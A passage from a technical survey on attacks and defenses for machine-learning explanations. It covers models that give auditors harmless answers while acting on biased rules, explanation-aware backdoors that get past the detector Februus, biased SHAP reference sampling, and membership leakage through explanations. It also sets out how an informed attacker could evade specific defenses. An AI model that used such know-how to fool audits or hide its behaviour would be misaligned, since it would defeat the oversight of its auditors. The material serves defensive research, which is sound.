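The set-valued explanation resolves the conflict between stability and useful advice, but it reveals the entire detector in one reply because it lists both options. A single counterfactual for the file at 0.3 would reveal only the boundary at 1.

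Only an explanation that is the same for every input reveals nothing in every setting, and it is useless to an analyst. But if the vendor has published the scorer's weights, exact SHAP values are faithful and stable, and they reveal nothing new about the scorer. The claim that no useful explanation can be faithful, stable and non-revealing at once therefore does not hold for all models. It can only apply where the model's behavior near the input is secret.

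### Where privacy and stability help each other

Limiting how much one record can affect an explanation can protect privacy and make the explanation more stable. In the malware scorer, swapping one of the 1,000 reference files changes the SHAP value for packing by at most 0.002, so a little noise can hide the effect of any one file. An attacker must therefore swap at least 600 files to cut that value from 1.4 to 0.2.

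Differentially private training applies a similar limit to the model. As Allana and colleagues describe it, the training algorithm caps the size of each record's contribution at every step and adds noise to the average. Removing one record then has little effect on the range of models that training might produce, or on explanations computed from them. But the noise can make two training runs on the same data produce different models, which could make the ranking of correlated features less stable. Allana and colleagues also report that in two earlier studies of membership inference, differentially private training made the attack less successful but also made the model less useful.

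Limiting the influence of a training record doesn't necessarily protect a model against inputs altered by an attacker. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which aspects of differentially private training made models vulnerable to adversarial examples, and a 2023 study by Zhang and Bu showing that differentially private models can be robust.

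### When stable predictions expose training records

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found a conflict between robust predictions and the privacy of training data. They studied image classifiers with defenses against evasion, most of which use some form of adversarial training. Ordinary training reduces the model's average error on its training records. Adversarial training instead reduces

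average over training records of (largest error within distance ε of the record).

The model has to be right throughout a neighborhood around each training record, which gives each record more influence over it. Training optimizes for this only around the training records, so the model behaves differently on records it hasn't seen.

Song and colleagues tested six defenses, three of which train against a provable worst case. They used one attack based on the model's confidence and two new attacks based on how the model responds to altered inputs. They measured success as the membership advantage, which is twice the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds 50%. All six defenses increased the risk. Compared with undefended models, the advantage was up to 4.5 times as large on Yale Face (face images), 2 times on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and 3.5 times on CIFAR-10.

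Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, repeated the test with a stronger attack. They point out that Song and colleagues' conventional attack relies on confidence, a poor guide to the records most at risk. When they tested a confidence attack on CIFAR-100, it was 75.6% accurate but identified only 0.08% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is worse than guessing. Their stronger attack trains many similar models, some with a given record and some without, and compares the models' confidence on that record.

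The table gives the share of members that this attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. PGD and TRADES are forms of adversarial training, and AWP is an addition that also makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

| Training method | CIFAR-10: members identified | CIFAR-10: test accuracy | CIFAR-100: members identified | CIFAR-100: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
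| Standard | 8.2% | 92.8% | 34.2% | 70.3% |
| PGD | 23.8% | 82.2% | 68.6% | 51.3% |
| TRADES | 17.9% | 80.0% | 60.2% | 49.0% |
| TRADES with AWP | 12.4% | 80.5% | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| PGD with AWP | 10.6% | 82.6% | 39.9% | 54.4% |

Models trained with every form of adversarial training leaked more on average than models trained normally, so results from the stronger attack support the 2019 finding. PGD at least doubled the leakage, while PGD with AWP increased it only slightly, and on CIFAR-10 that increase was within the variation between models. Li and colleagues also found that, among adversarially trained models, the more robust ones did not necessarily leak more.

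Adversarial training can put more than training records at risk. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* also cites a 2022 study in which model extraction was often more effective against adversarially trained models, and a 2019 study in which adversarial training made some reconstruction attacks on low-resolution images possible for the first time.

These studies concern stable predictions, and their membership inference attacks used no explanations. They matter here because a vendor may use the same kind of training to get steadier gradients. Günther and colleagues note that ordinary image classifiers often have noisy gradients, while the gradients of robust ones often make sense to people. A vendor who retrains a detector for this reason may expose more training records through its predictions. Marginal leakage would miss this because it subtracts whatever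 the predictions reveal, so the vendor would also have to compare attacks on the product before and after retraining. Both studies used images, so the size of the effect on malware or traffic detectors is unknown.

### Pairwise results under different definitions

No published theorem appears to cover fidelity, stability and leakage together. Caraker and colleagues come closest in form, but their third property is a ranking without ties, which is unrelated to leakage. They describe their result as complementary to Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem because it concerns correlated features, whereas that theorem concerns complete and linear methods. Suzuki and Wang prove a limit on short, completely faithful explanations and conclude from it that institutions should expect AI explanations to remain unfaithful.

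The three-way claim therefore rests on results about pairs of properties, which do not combine into a proof because they define the properties differently. Fidelity means satisfying the sum rule in one theorem, ordering features correctly in another and giving useful advice in a third. Stability can be judged against a changed input or a retrained model, and the leaked information can be about the model, its training data or the explained file.

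Two reasonable measures of leakage can give different results for the same explanation. An anchor is a rule with a stated precision, the share of the inputs it covers that receive the same verdict. By the local-copy argument, the reader of an anchor with 99% precision can predict the verdict for 99% of the inputs it covers. But Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor with less than 100% precision is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. Such a tree can fit almost any finite set of labels in the remaining 1%, so the set of possible models is as complex as before. An attacker who needs only one file to pass would care more about predicting verdicts than about narrowing the set of possible models.

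### Different explanations for different readers

A vendor can give its analysts full attributions and give people who submit files only a verdict, so that malware authors no longer receive a local copy of the model. Information can still leak through the analysts, since a stolen report reveals everything that a faithful explanation does. The vendor also has to withhold exact scores, because an attacker could use them to run LIME without the vendor's help.

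Günther and colleagues' results suggest that the vendor could publish the gradient but give its stability guarantee only to analysts, since a gradient becomes informative when it comes with such a guarantee. But an adaptive attacker may be able to estimate how fast the gradients change by requesting several of them.

With separate explanations, honest readers who see only the public version lose advice on how to fix a wrongly flagged program, and they can't tell whether the vendor has chosen a reassuring version. Günther and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who show that developers can build models that always come with harmless-looking explanations. Vendors may also be unable to withhold reasons where the law requires them, as Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act does for some decisions.

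### Rules that hide the boundary

A logical explanation gives conditions that are enough to produce the verdict. For the flagged file, one such explanation is the rule "every file that is packed, unsigned and without version information is flagged". Such files score at least 1.5, which is enough to be flagged, so the rule is always right. If the features vary independently, the rule covers 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 4.8% of files. It gives the same reason for all of them and reveals none of the weights.

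A malware author learns less from this rule than from a counterfactual. To evade the scorer, the author must break at least one of the rule's three conditions, but breaking only one leaves this file flagged. The counterfactual gives the author two changes that work.

The vendor can reveal even less by adding an unnecessary condition. If the rule also requires an autorun key, it covers only files with exactly the same four features, whose verdict the author already knows. Hiding the boundary this way leaves the rule's precision at 100% but reduces its coverage, so an analyst can no longer apply it to any other kind of file.

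Rules still leak information about the scorer if an attacker can collect them. Four rules with three conditions each cover all five feature combinations that the scorer flags, so an attacker who collected all four and knew the list was complete could reproduce its verdicts exactly.

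## Defenses against distorted explanations and attackers who knew them

An attacker can distort an explanation by altering the input, the model, or the rest of the system that produces it, such as the reference data behind SHAP values. Noppel and Wressnegger, whose survey divides attacks this way, found that defenses against distorted explanations were scarce compared with defenses against wrong predictions. In a security product, a malware author usually controls only the input. An insider or the supplier of a ready-made detector may also control the model or the reference data, so a defense that stops the malware author can be useless against the supplier.

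### Models that answer auditors differently

Many of the variations that LIME and the most common version of SHAP send to a model could never occur in practice, which makes them easy to recognize. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this to build models that make biased decisions about real people but give the explainer harmless answers. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, write such a model as

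f(x) = biased rule(x) if d(x) = 1, and harmless rule(x) otherwise.

Here d is an extra classifier that outputs 1 when a query looks like a real record. To train it, the attacker needs only some real records and variations of them generated the way an explainer would.

A supplier could do the same with a malware detector that clears every file signed by one favored company. When a customer runs LIME, d detects the odd combinations of features that LIME generates and an ordinary scorer handles them instead, so the customer sees sensible weights for packing and autorun keys.

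Carmichael and Scheirer reproduced the attack on three tabular datasets: COMPAS (records of criminal defendants in Florida), German Credit, and Communities and Crime. In COMPAS, the biased rule rated defendants as high risk exactly when they were African American, and the harmless rule used one or two random features unrelated to the defendant. With LIME, the doctored model followed the biased rule for 99% of real defendants.

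Their defense starts with realistic records that the auditor has collected independently. The auditor runs the model on these records and then checks whether its answer to each new query fits the answers for the 15 nearest records:

score = D_other / (D_other + D_same).

D_same is the greatest distance from the query to a neighbor with the same verdict, and D_other is the greatest distance to a neighbor with a different verdict. Suppose the model calls a query low risk, and its low-risk neighbors lie up to 3 away but its high-risk neighbors only up to 1. The score is then 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, which suggests that the answer is abnormal.

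CAD-Detect compares these scores between real records and the explainer's variations, and a large gap suggests that the model treats the two differently. CAD-Defend discards variations with low scores and generates new ones until it has enough to compute the explanation.

The table shows the rank correlation for how well the explanations ranked the features the model really used above the others. The attacks on COMPAS and on Communities and Crime are the versions with two random features.

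| Dataset and explainer | Honest use of the biased rule | Attack | Attack, with CAD-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| German Credit, LIME | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| German Credit, SHAP | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Communities and Crime, LIME | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Communities and Crime, SHAP | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

CAD-Defend raised the correlation in every row. In the last row, though, SHAP ranked the features badly even without the attack, so the attack had little to distort. With LIME on Communities and Crime, an attack that used one random feature also kept the sensitive feature out of first place despite the defense.

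CAD-Detect caught every attack without a false alarm, but for LIME this required a gap threshold between 0.11 and 0.12. An honest COMPAS model had a gap of 0.11 and the doctored Communities and Crime models had a gap of 0.12, with standard deviations of about 0.01 over ten runs. A threshold set before seeing these results could easily have missed an attack or flagged an honest model. For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 worked.

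In all these tests the attacker ran the attack as Slack and colleagues had designed it, with no knowledge of the defense. Carmichael and Scheirer say they did not consider an adversary who uses the attack irregularly, and they cite work by Schneider and colleagues showing that explanations manipulated only occasionally are hard to detect. In their tests of LIME on Communities and Crime, the gap was 0.09 for the honest model and 0.12 for the doctored one. If the company gave false answers near only half of the audited records, the gap would be about 0.105, which is below the required threshold. CAD-Defend should be less vulnerable to this tactic because it checks each variation separately.

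An attacker could also choose a better harmless rule. The score drops only when an answer disagrees with the answers for nearby real records. A rule based on a random feature often gives answers that disagree. A rule based on a close proxy for race, such as a person's neighborhood, would do so much less often, and the explanation would still attribute nothing to race itself.

Other defenses make the variations more realistic, so d has more trouble recognizing them. Carmichael and Scheirer describe three that weaken the attack: Neighborhood SHAP, which uses reference records close to the explained one; EMaP, whose variations follow the shape of the data; and CLIME, which relies on experts to specify which combinations are possible. The classifier d was 99% accurate at recognizing LIME's variations in all three datasets but only 71–85% accurate with SHAP's, which are more realistic. Because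 of d's mistakes, the doctored German Credit model also followed the attacker's biased rule for only 83% of real applicants.

Checking the model's answers does not help when an attacker manipulates only the reference data. *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that leaves the model unchanged and searches for a biased sample of reference records that reduces the credit given to a sensitive feature while still passing the auditor's statistical tests. The attack cut that credit by up to 90%. Adding packed files to the malware scorer's reference collection was a crude version of this attack, since anyone who compared the sample with the full collection would notice. The obvious remedy is for the auditor to draw the reference sample, which requires access to the full data.

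The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes results like these as a limit on what any post-hoc audit can guarantee, but adds that useful audits remain possible in practice. For a customer buying a detector, this suggests testing it on real files as well as reading its explanations, because the doctored model has to show its true behavior on real inputs.

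### Averaging several explanation methods

An attacker who alters an input to distort one explanation method may not distort the others. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, therefore scale several attributions so that each adds up to one, and then average them. They support this with an identity about squared errors:

average error of the methods = error of their average + average distance of the methods from their average.

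Suppose packing's true share in a verdict is 0.4 and three methods report 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Their squared errors average 0.037. The average of their reports is 0.5, which has a squared error of only 0.01. The difference, 0.027, is the variance among the three reports. The squared error of the averaged report is never larger than the methods' average squared error, though it may be larger than that of the best method.

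The identity assumes one true explanation, but correct methods can measure different things, as SHAP, LIME and the gradient did for the flagged file in the malware scorer. Scaling and averaging their results for version information gives −0.14, which measures none of those things. Averaging is safer when the methods measure roughly the same thing, but such methods are also more likely to share a weakness. Noppel and Wressnegger note that attacks carry over to some extent between methods of the same family, or when the attacker aims for this.

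Rieger and Hansen tested two attackers on VGG16, a pretrained image network, using 100 ImageNet photographs. Both attackers knew the network's weights and could alter the photographs. The first did not know which explanation method the defender used. When it targeted Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network, its alterations mostly failed to distort LRP. The second knew that the defender averaged the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and LRP, and attacked that average directly.

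The table reports two attacks by people who knew the defense. The first pushed a photograph's explanation toward that of another photograph, and the gain columns give the increase in similarity between the two explanations. The second was meant to remove all attributions from a central square covering a quarter of the picture.

| Explanation attacked | Gain in correlation with target | Gain in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Attribution left in the square | Change to the photograph (mean squared) |
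|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 6% | 0.0027 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 2% | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1% | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 4% | 0.0102 |
| Average of three methods | 0.54 | 0.24 | 14% | 0.0013 |

The average was still badly distorted, but it was harder to distort than any single method, a better result than most defenses achieve against an informed attacker. A gain of 0.54 moves an explanation a long way toward a false one, and the blanking attack removed 86% of what the square should have shown.

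The last column weakens the comparison further. The attack on the average changed the photographs least, which Rieger and Hansen take as a sign of robustness. But all the changes were invisible, so an attacker could have altered the photographs more. A fair test would allow every attack the same amount of change and run each one until it stopped improving. Without that, some of the average's advantage may come from a weaker attack.

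Keeping the methods secret would help only if attackers could not learn from what the product displays. Pesce and Wei (2025), in *eXIAA*, distorted explanations without access to a model's weights, using only the predictions and explanations it returns. Their attack alters the image in a single step. They tested it on two ImageNet models and three explanation methods, and report dramatically different explanations with unchanged predicted probabilities. Attackers can also see how an averaged explanation responds to altered images if a product displays it, so in principle the same approach applies.

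Averaging gives little protection when the attacker can alter the model. Rieger and Hansen report that Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) changed a network's weights, which distorted every explanation method they considered. Rieger and Hansen exclude this attacker because they regard altered inputs as the more realistic threat. That is reasonable when the attacker is a malware author, but not when a customer downloads a detector from an unknown source.

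### Smoothing the model or the explanation

Smoothing reduces the sharp bends that make gradients easy to distort, either by using softplus units or by averaging the explanation over noisy copies of the input. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that softplus needs one pass through the network, while averaging needs one per noisy copy, so averaging over 50 copies takes 50 times as long.

Dombrowski and colleagues' curvature bound holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defender smoothed the network, but it must be tight enough to be useful. A small β tightens the bound but makes the explanation less faithful to the deployed network, and Rieger and Hansen object to using one architecture to make decisions and another to explain them.

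Training the detector with softplus units from the start avoids that mismatch. Noppel and Wressnegger review other ways to flatten a network during training, including penalties on large weights and on second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. In their 2020 tests of such training, Dombrowski and colleagues used random noise rather than a deliberate attack. Random noise can also help prove guarantees for some explanations.

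Noppel's dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), proposes extending adversarial training from predictions to explanations. The network trains on inputs altered to distort its explanations, which tests it against an informed attacker throughout training. Like adversarial training for predictions, this method may expose more of the training data.

The curvature bound protects the network only as long as its weights stay the same. Someone who controls the weights can undo the smoothing without touching the softplus units. If β is 5, multiplying a unit's input by 10 and dividing its output by 10 gives

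(1/10) × softplus₅(10x) = (1/50) × ln(1 + e^(50x)) = softplus₅₀(x).

The unit now bends ten times as sharply. A customer who checked only that the network used gentle units would notice nothing.

In *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024) tested smoothing against similar tampering by planting backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with softplus units at β = 5. In the dual attack, which changes both the prediction and the explanation, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer for 93–100% of the images containing the trigger (the pattern that activates the backdoor), depending on the explanation method. The explanations were also badly distorted despite smoothing. Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer, had an error of 0.29 with smoothing, compared with 0.35 in a comparable attack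 on an ordinary network.

### Detectors that rely on explanations

Some defenses use explanations to detect attacks on predictions, since an explanation may highlight something strange in an image. These defenses are only as reliable as the explanations they use, and two prominent examples failed in different ways.

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proposed AmI, a defense for face-recognition networks against altered photographs. AmI looks for the neurons that respond to features people recognize, such as eyes and noses, and builds a copy of the network with those neurons strengthened. If the copy and the original identify a face differently, AmI rejects the photograph. In the paper's tests, AmI detected 94% of altered photographs from seven kinds of attack and wrongly rejected 9.91% of normal ones.

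In his reply, *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) reduced AmI's detection rate to 0% for attacks that aim only to cause some wrong answer. These attacks did not take AmI into account, so its success in the original evaluation must have depended on the particular attacks its designers chose. Carlini could check this quickly because the designers had published their code.

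Februus, from 2020, removes backdoor triggers from images. Because the trigger determines the model's prediction, a faithful explanation highlights it. Februus uses Grad-CAM to find the highlighted region, cuts it out and fills the gap with plausible image content.

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, planted backdoors that also control the explanation. As Noppel explains, the attacker starts with a good classifier and continues to train it on normal images mixed with images that contain the trigger, minimizing

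(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × distance between the explanation and the one the attacker wants.

The weight λ balances the two aims. To hide a trigger, the attacker sets the target explanation to the one the original classifier gave for the same image without the trigger. Grad-CAM then highlights the dog or the truck as usual, and nothing in the explanation leads Februus to cut out the trigger. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that such backdoors can bypass Februus.

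These backdoors reduce accuracy only slightly. In one test on CIFAR-10, Noppel used a trigger of 4 × 4 pixels, which covers 1.6% of the image, to replace the Grad-CAM explanation with a square chosen by the attacker. The original classifier was 91.9% accurate. The tampered one was 91.6% accurate on normal images and 89.3% on images with the trigger, so a customer who checked only its accuracy would have accepted it. One classifier could hold four triggers, each with its own false explanation. Accuracy fell further when the attack targeted the plain gradient, to 81.6% on images with the trigger.

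When Kadir and colleagues repeated the disguised attack, the classifier gave the attacker's answer for every image with the trigger, and the error in the Grad-CAM explanations was only 0.02, compared with 0.01 on normal images.

The attack also applies outside image classification. Noppel includes a case study on Drebin, the Android malware dataset used for the detector that Warnecke and colleagues explained, in which the backdoor changes both the classification and its explanation. Unused strings would make convenient triggers because malware authors can add them freely.

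A defender who learns to find these backdoors in the weights may still miss a newer design. Noppel's composite attacks use poisoned training data to plant an ordinary backdoor that controls the prediction, and the attacker later alters each input to produce a suitable explanation. Because the model never stores the false explanation, inspecting the model can reveal only the prediction backdoor.

### Removing the layers that carry the backdoor

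Kadir and colleagues looked for the place where the explanation-aware backdoors sit. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals between other layers. At prediction time, each of them computes

output = γ × (signal − stored mean) / √(stored variance) + β,

where γ and β are learned numbers (this β has nothing to do with the sharpness of softplus). Kadir and colleagues compared 36 tampered networks with their originals. Where batch normalization was present, all the layers had changed only slightly. Where it was absent or its learned numbers stayed fixed, the other layers changed much more. They concluded that the learned numbers in these layers help to carry the backdoor.

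One defense drops the network's stored and learned normalization values. In each channel, it instead computes (signal − current mean) / √(current variance), using the mean and variance of the images the network is currently processing. The customer makes this change after receiving the network, without retraining it.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a dual attack and for an explanation-preserving attack, which changes only the prediction. Attack success is the share of images with the trigger that the model gave the attacker's chosen label. It was 100% in all six cases before the defense. Relevance-CAM is a method related to Grad-CAM that borrows from LRP.

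| Attack | Explanation method | Explanation error before defense | Explanation error after | Attack success after | Accuracy on triggered images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | Gradient | 0.21 | 0.03 | 4% | 75% |
| Dual | Grad-CAM | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1% | 84% |
| Dual | Relevance-CAM | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1% | 85% |
| Explanation-preserving | Gradient | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3% | 41% |
| Explanation-preserving | Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0% | 83% |
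| Explanation-preserving | Relevance-CAM | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1% | 89% |

The defense worked well for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. It was much less reliable for attacks designed around the plain gradient, where the classifier could often give some other wrong answer even when the attack's success rate was low. On the GTSRB traffic signs, the explanation-preserving attack on the gradient still succeeded 57% of the time. Results also depended on how the attacker measured similarity between explanations. When the attack used a measure closer to human vision, the defense reduced the error in gradient explanations only from 0.50 to 0.40.

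Kadir and colleagues considered attackers who adapt to avoid the defense. One attacker trained the backdoor with the defense's normalization already in place. With the same normalization at prediction time, the tampered networks averaged 47.4% accuracy on normal images, compared with 91.3% for the originals. Another attacker altered only the weights outside the batch normalization layers, which left accuracy at 37.5%. Any customer who tests a network before using it would reject one with accuracy this low.

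That is evidence against two specific attacks, and it shows little about how far a determined attacker could get. The accuracies varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points for the 47.4% figure. An attacker could also look for settings that preserve accuracy, since they need only one network that passes the customer's test.

Attackers may find it easier to leave out batch normalization altogether. Kadir and colleagues planted backdoors in networks built without these layers, and every attack on the predictions succeeded 100% of the time. Their defense works by replacing these layers, so it can't protect such networks, and they leave this case to future work. A customer who downloads a finished network usually takes whatever design the supplier chose. Customers could refuse models without batch normalization, but many security classifiers, including decision trees, legitimately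 have no such layers.

Even when the defense works, it can give the same image different explanations at different times. It performs best when the network processes more than five images at once, and each image's explanation then depends on the others in the batch. Noppel adds that the victim in this defense changes the model's architecture by replacing parts of it after receiving it, which differs from the setting in which he studied the attack.

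### Which defenses held

The table sorts the eight defenses by how they fared against attackers who knew about them. Researchers tested six on images and two on tabular records about people, but none on a security classifier. The Drebin case study is an attack on such a classifier and doesn't test any of these defenses.

The image results carry over only partly to security. An image attacker can change every pixel slightly, but a malware author working with yes/no features has to add or remove whole features, and often can't remove the ones that make the program work. This makes it harder to find changes that distort averaged or smoothed explanations. However, adding features is often easy, and a pattern is easier to hide from an analyst in a file with thousands of strings than in a photograph.

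| Outcome | Defense | What informed attackers achieved | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | AmI | Carlini cut detection to 0% for attacks seeking any wrong answer, without even adapting to the defense | Faces |
| Broken | Februus | Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger made the explanation ignore the trigger | Images |
| Broken | Softplus units against a tampered model | Kadir and colleagues' dual attack succeeded for 93–100% of triggered images | Images |
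| Broken | Statistical tests of SHAP's reference sample | Laberge and colleagues cut a sensitive feature's credit by up to 90% and passed the tests | Tabular |
| Tested and partly standing | Averaging several explanation methods, against altered inputs | The designers' own attack gained 0.54 in correlation with a false explanation, compared with 0.74–0.82 for single methods | Images |
| Tested and partly standing | Replacing batch normalization | The designers' own attacks ruined the network's accuracy, but networks without these layers remain unprotected | Images |
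| Not tested this way by its designers | CAD-Detect and CAD-Defend | The designers used the original attack and left irregular use aside | Tabular |
| Not tested this way by its designers | Training for low curvature, against altered inputs | The 2020 experiments used random noise | Images |

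## Defenses against leakage and attackers who knew them

Unlike defenses against distortion, which are meant to keep an explanation correct, defenses against leakage deliberately make it less informative. A vendor can blur an explanation before releasing it, leave out details or add noise to the predictions that come with it. Few published tests include an attacker who knows about these changes. Such an attacker can train the attack on the altered explanations, combine the answers to many requests or exploit whatever the vendor left unprotected.

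### Tuning explanations until an attack fails

*DeepLeak*, by Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (January 2026), covers 15 explanation methods for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. It aims to hide which images were in the training data. The attacker trains a stand-in for the target, called a shadow model, on known images. The attacker then generates explanations of the shadow model's answers on those images (members) and on others (non-members), and trains a second model to tell the two groups apart from the explanations alone. Leakage is the share of members that this attack identifies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

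The attack was weak at first, identifying between 0.07% and 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10, depending on the explanation method, compared with 0.1% for guessing. It improved greatly when the shadow model's non-members came from a different distribution of images, rising from 0.07% to 10.38% with SmoothGrad. The paper does not make clear whether the non-members in the final test also came from a different distribution. If they did, part of the score reflects how easily the attack distinguishes two collections of images. For explanations by anchors on CIFAR-100, the attack found 43% of members of an ordinary model and 62% of members of a model trained with differential privacy, which is hard to explain if the score measures only membership.

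Ben Hmida and colleagues hardened the methods in two ways. Ten methods have settings of their own, and a search looked for settings that leaked less. LIME and SHAP, for example, score groups of pixels, and using fewer groups reveals less. The other five, including the plain gradient, have no such settings, so the search tuned three changes to their output:

1. Clipping cuts every attribution to a fixed range.
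2. Masking sets weak attributions to zero.
3. Noise adds a random number to each attribution.

For the flagged file in the four-feature malware scorer, clipping SHAP values at 1.0 and masking those below 0.85 would change them from 1.4, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.08 to 1.0, 0.9, 0 and 1.0, before any noise is added. The analyst would no longer see that the autorun key contributed, or that packing mattered more than the missing version information.

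For each explanation method, the search tried 20 settings against each of three versions of the attack. The table shows some of the results.

| Explanation method | Dataset | Members identified before | Members identified after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency map) | CIFAR-100 | 18.84% | 0.00% |
| SHAP | GTSRB | 28.83% | 0.29% |
| SmoothGrad | CIFAR-10 | 10.38% | 0.84% |
| Integrated Gradients | CIFAR-100 | 16.42% | 4.02% |
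| Integrated Gradients | GTSRB | 43.52% | 15.88% |
| Anchors | CIFAR-10 | 45.44% | 14.16% |
| Anchors | CIFAR-100 | 43.32% | 20.02% |

The paper reports that hardening cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, although the reductions in its full table run from 54% to 100%. Even a large reduction can leave a serious leak. At 20.02%, an attacker who tested all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images would identify about 10,000 of them while wrongly flagging about 10 of the 10,000 images outside the training set. The 15.88% for Integrated Gradients partly reflects Ben Hmida and colleagues' choice to put stability ahead of secrecy for that method.

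The GTSRB figures are also imprecise. That dataset had only 1,500 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows one or two mistakes, and reclassifying a single image could change the result noticeably.

### Why the reported cost is so small

*DeepLeak* reports an average utility loss of at most 3.3%, but this figure does not measure fidelity. Ben Hmida and colleagues considered measuring infidelity but dropped it because its values were inconsistent, ranging from 10 to 100 for some methods and from 1,000 to 40,000 for others. Such different scales make it hard to compare methods with each other, but they don't prevent comparing the same method before and after hardening, which is what matters here.

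The paper uses sensitivity instead:

sensitivity = largest value of ‖h(x̃) − h(x)‖ over inputs x̃ close to x.

A lower value counts as better. This is a measure of stability, so an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score.

Noise alone can also improve the utility score. On GTSRB, it lowered the sensitivity of gradient maps by 88%, which counts as a large gain in utility under this measure. Ben Hmida and colleagues explain that the added noise masks the small input changes used in the test.

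The malware scorer shows one way this can happen. Common software for this measure divides the change in an explanation by the explanation's overall size, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Removing the autorun key changes one SHAP value by 1.0, and the original explanation has a size of 2.14, so its sensitivity is 0.47. Now suppose the product adds 5 to every SHAP value, with or without the autorun key. The change is still 1.0, but the size rises to 12.1 and the sensitivity falls to 0.08, an 82% improvement. The analyst, however, now sees four values of around 6.

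### Whether the attacker learned from the hardened explanations

The attacker in *DeepLeak* cannot see the explanation method or its settings, so it doesn't know the defense. The published algorithm takes the attack model as a fixed input to the search. *DeepLeak* does not state that the attacker retrained on hardened explanations, and it does not test an attacker who combines repeated answers.

The selection of results also favors the defense. The three versions of the attack were the best of 20 against unhardened explanations, and the search then selected settings on which those three did badly. The "before" figures are therefore close to the attack's best case and the "after" figures close to its worst, which tends to exaggerate the drop.

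Retraining the attack can matter a great deal, as Shokri and colleagues' variance attack shows on the malware scorer. Without noise, the gradient of the flagged, packed file had a variance of 0.04, and that of the unpacked version had 0.48. An attacker with a threshold of 0.1 judges only the packed file to be a training record. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 adds 0.27 to each variance on average, raising them to about 0.31 and 0.75. Both variances now usually exceed the old threshold, so the defense seems to work. But the packed file still tends to have the lower variance, so an attacker who raises the threshold to 0.5 recovers part of the signal.

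The same doubt applies to the fraud-detection study by Gul and Homayounvala. Three simulated banks each trained a model on their own transactions, and the system combined the three models. The defense limits the overall size of each SHAP explanation to 0.8 and adds noise. It protects information about which transactions were in the training data.

| System | Attack accuracy | Top ten features kept | Quality of fraud predictions (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) |
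|---|---|---|---|
| One central model | 61.67% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Combined model, no noise | 51.58% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Combined model, noise on explanations | 49.75% | 80% | 0.90 |
| Combined model, noise inside the model | 49.92% | 70% | 0.50 |

Most of the fall in attack accuracy came before any noise was added. The test used 1,200 explanations, so an attacker who guessed would typically score within about 1.4 percentage points of 50%. The combined model was already close to that range without noise, and the further drop of 1.83 points came from a single run and could be chance. The last row shows that the placement of noise matters, since the same amount inside the model left it unable to detect fraud.

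Gul and Homayounvala describe their attacker as non-adaptive and leave retraining on noisy explanations to future work. But they also say they trained the attack in the same way for all four systems, including the noisy one, so it is unclear whether the attacker had learned from noisy explanations. Their privacy budget is also doubtful, because they set the noise using a limit on the square root of the summed squares, while the type of noise they used requires a limit on the summed absolute values. With 40 features, that sum can be several times larger.

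In attribute-inference experiments by Allana and colleagues, adding noise to explanations made the attack less successful in 119 of 128 tests. Synthetic training data and differentially private training helped in fewer than half of their tests. Simple random noise did about as well as noise calibrated for differential privacy.

Allana and colleagues suggest that the noise worked by misleading the attack's classifier, an effect that retraining may undo. Fidelity scores mostly stayed near their original level even where the attack did little better than guessing. Random noise can't target only the sensitive information, so those scores may be poor at detecting noise. The study didn't test attacks that combine repeated answers.

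### Averaging out the noise

An attacker can remove fresh noise without a better attack model. Take again the malware product that adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each SHAP value. After n submissions of the flagged file, the average answer has a typical error of

0.5 / √n.

| Answers averaged | Noise left in each SHAP value | Error in the weight for packing | Chance that version information ranks above packing |
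|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 33% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 3 in a million |

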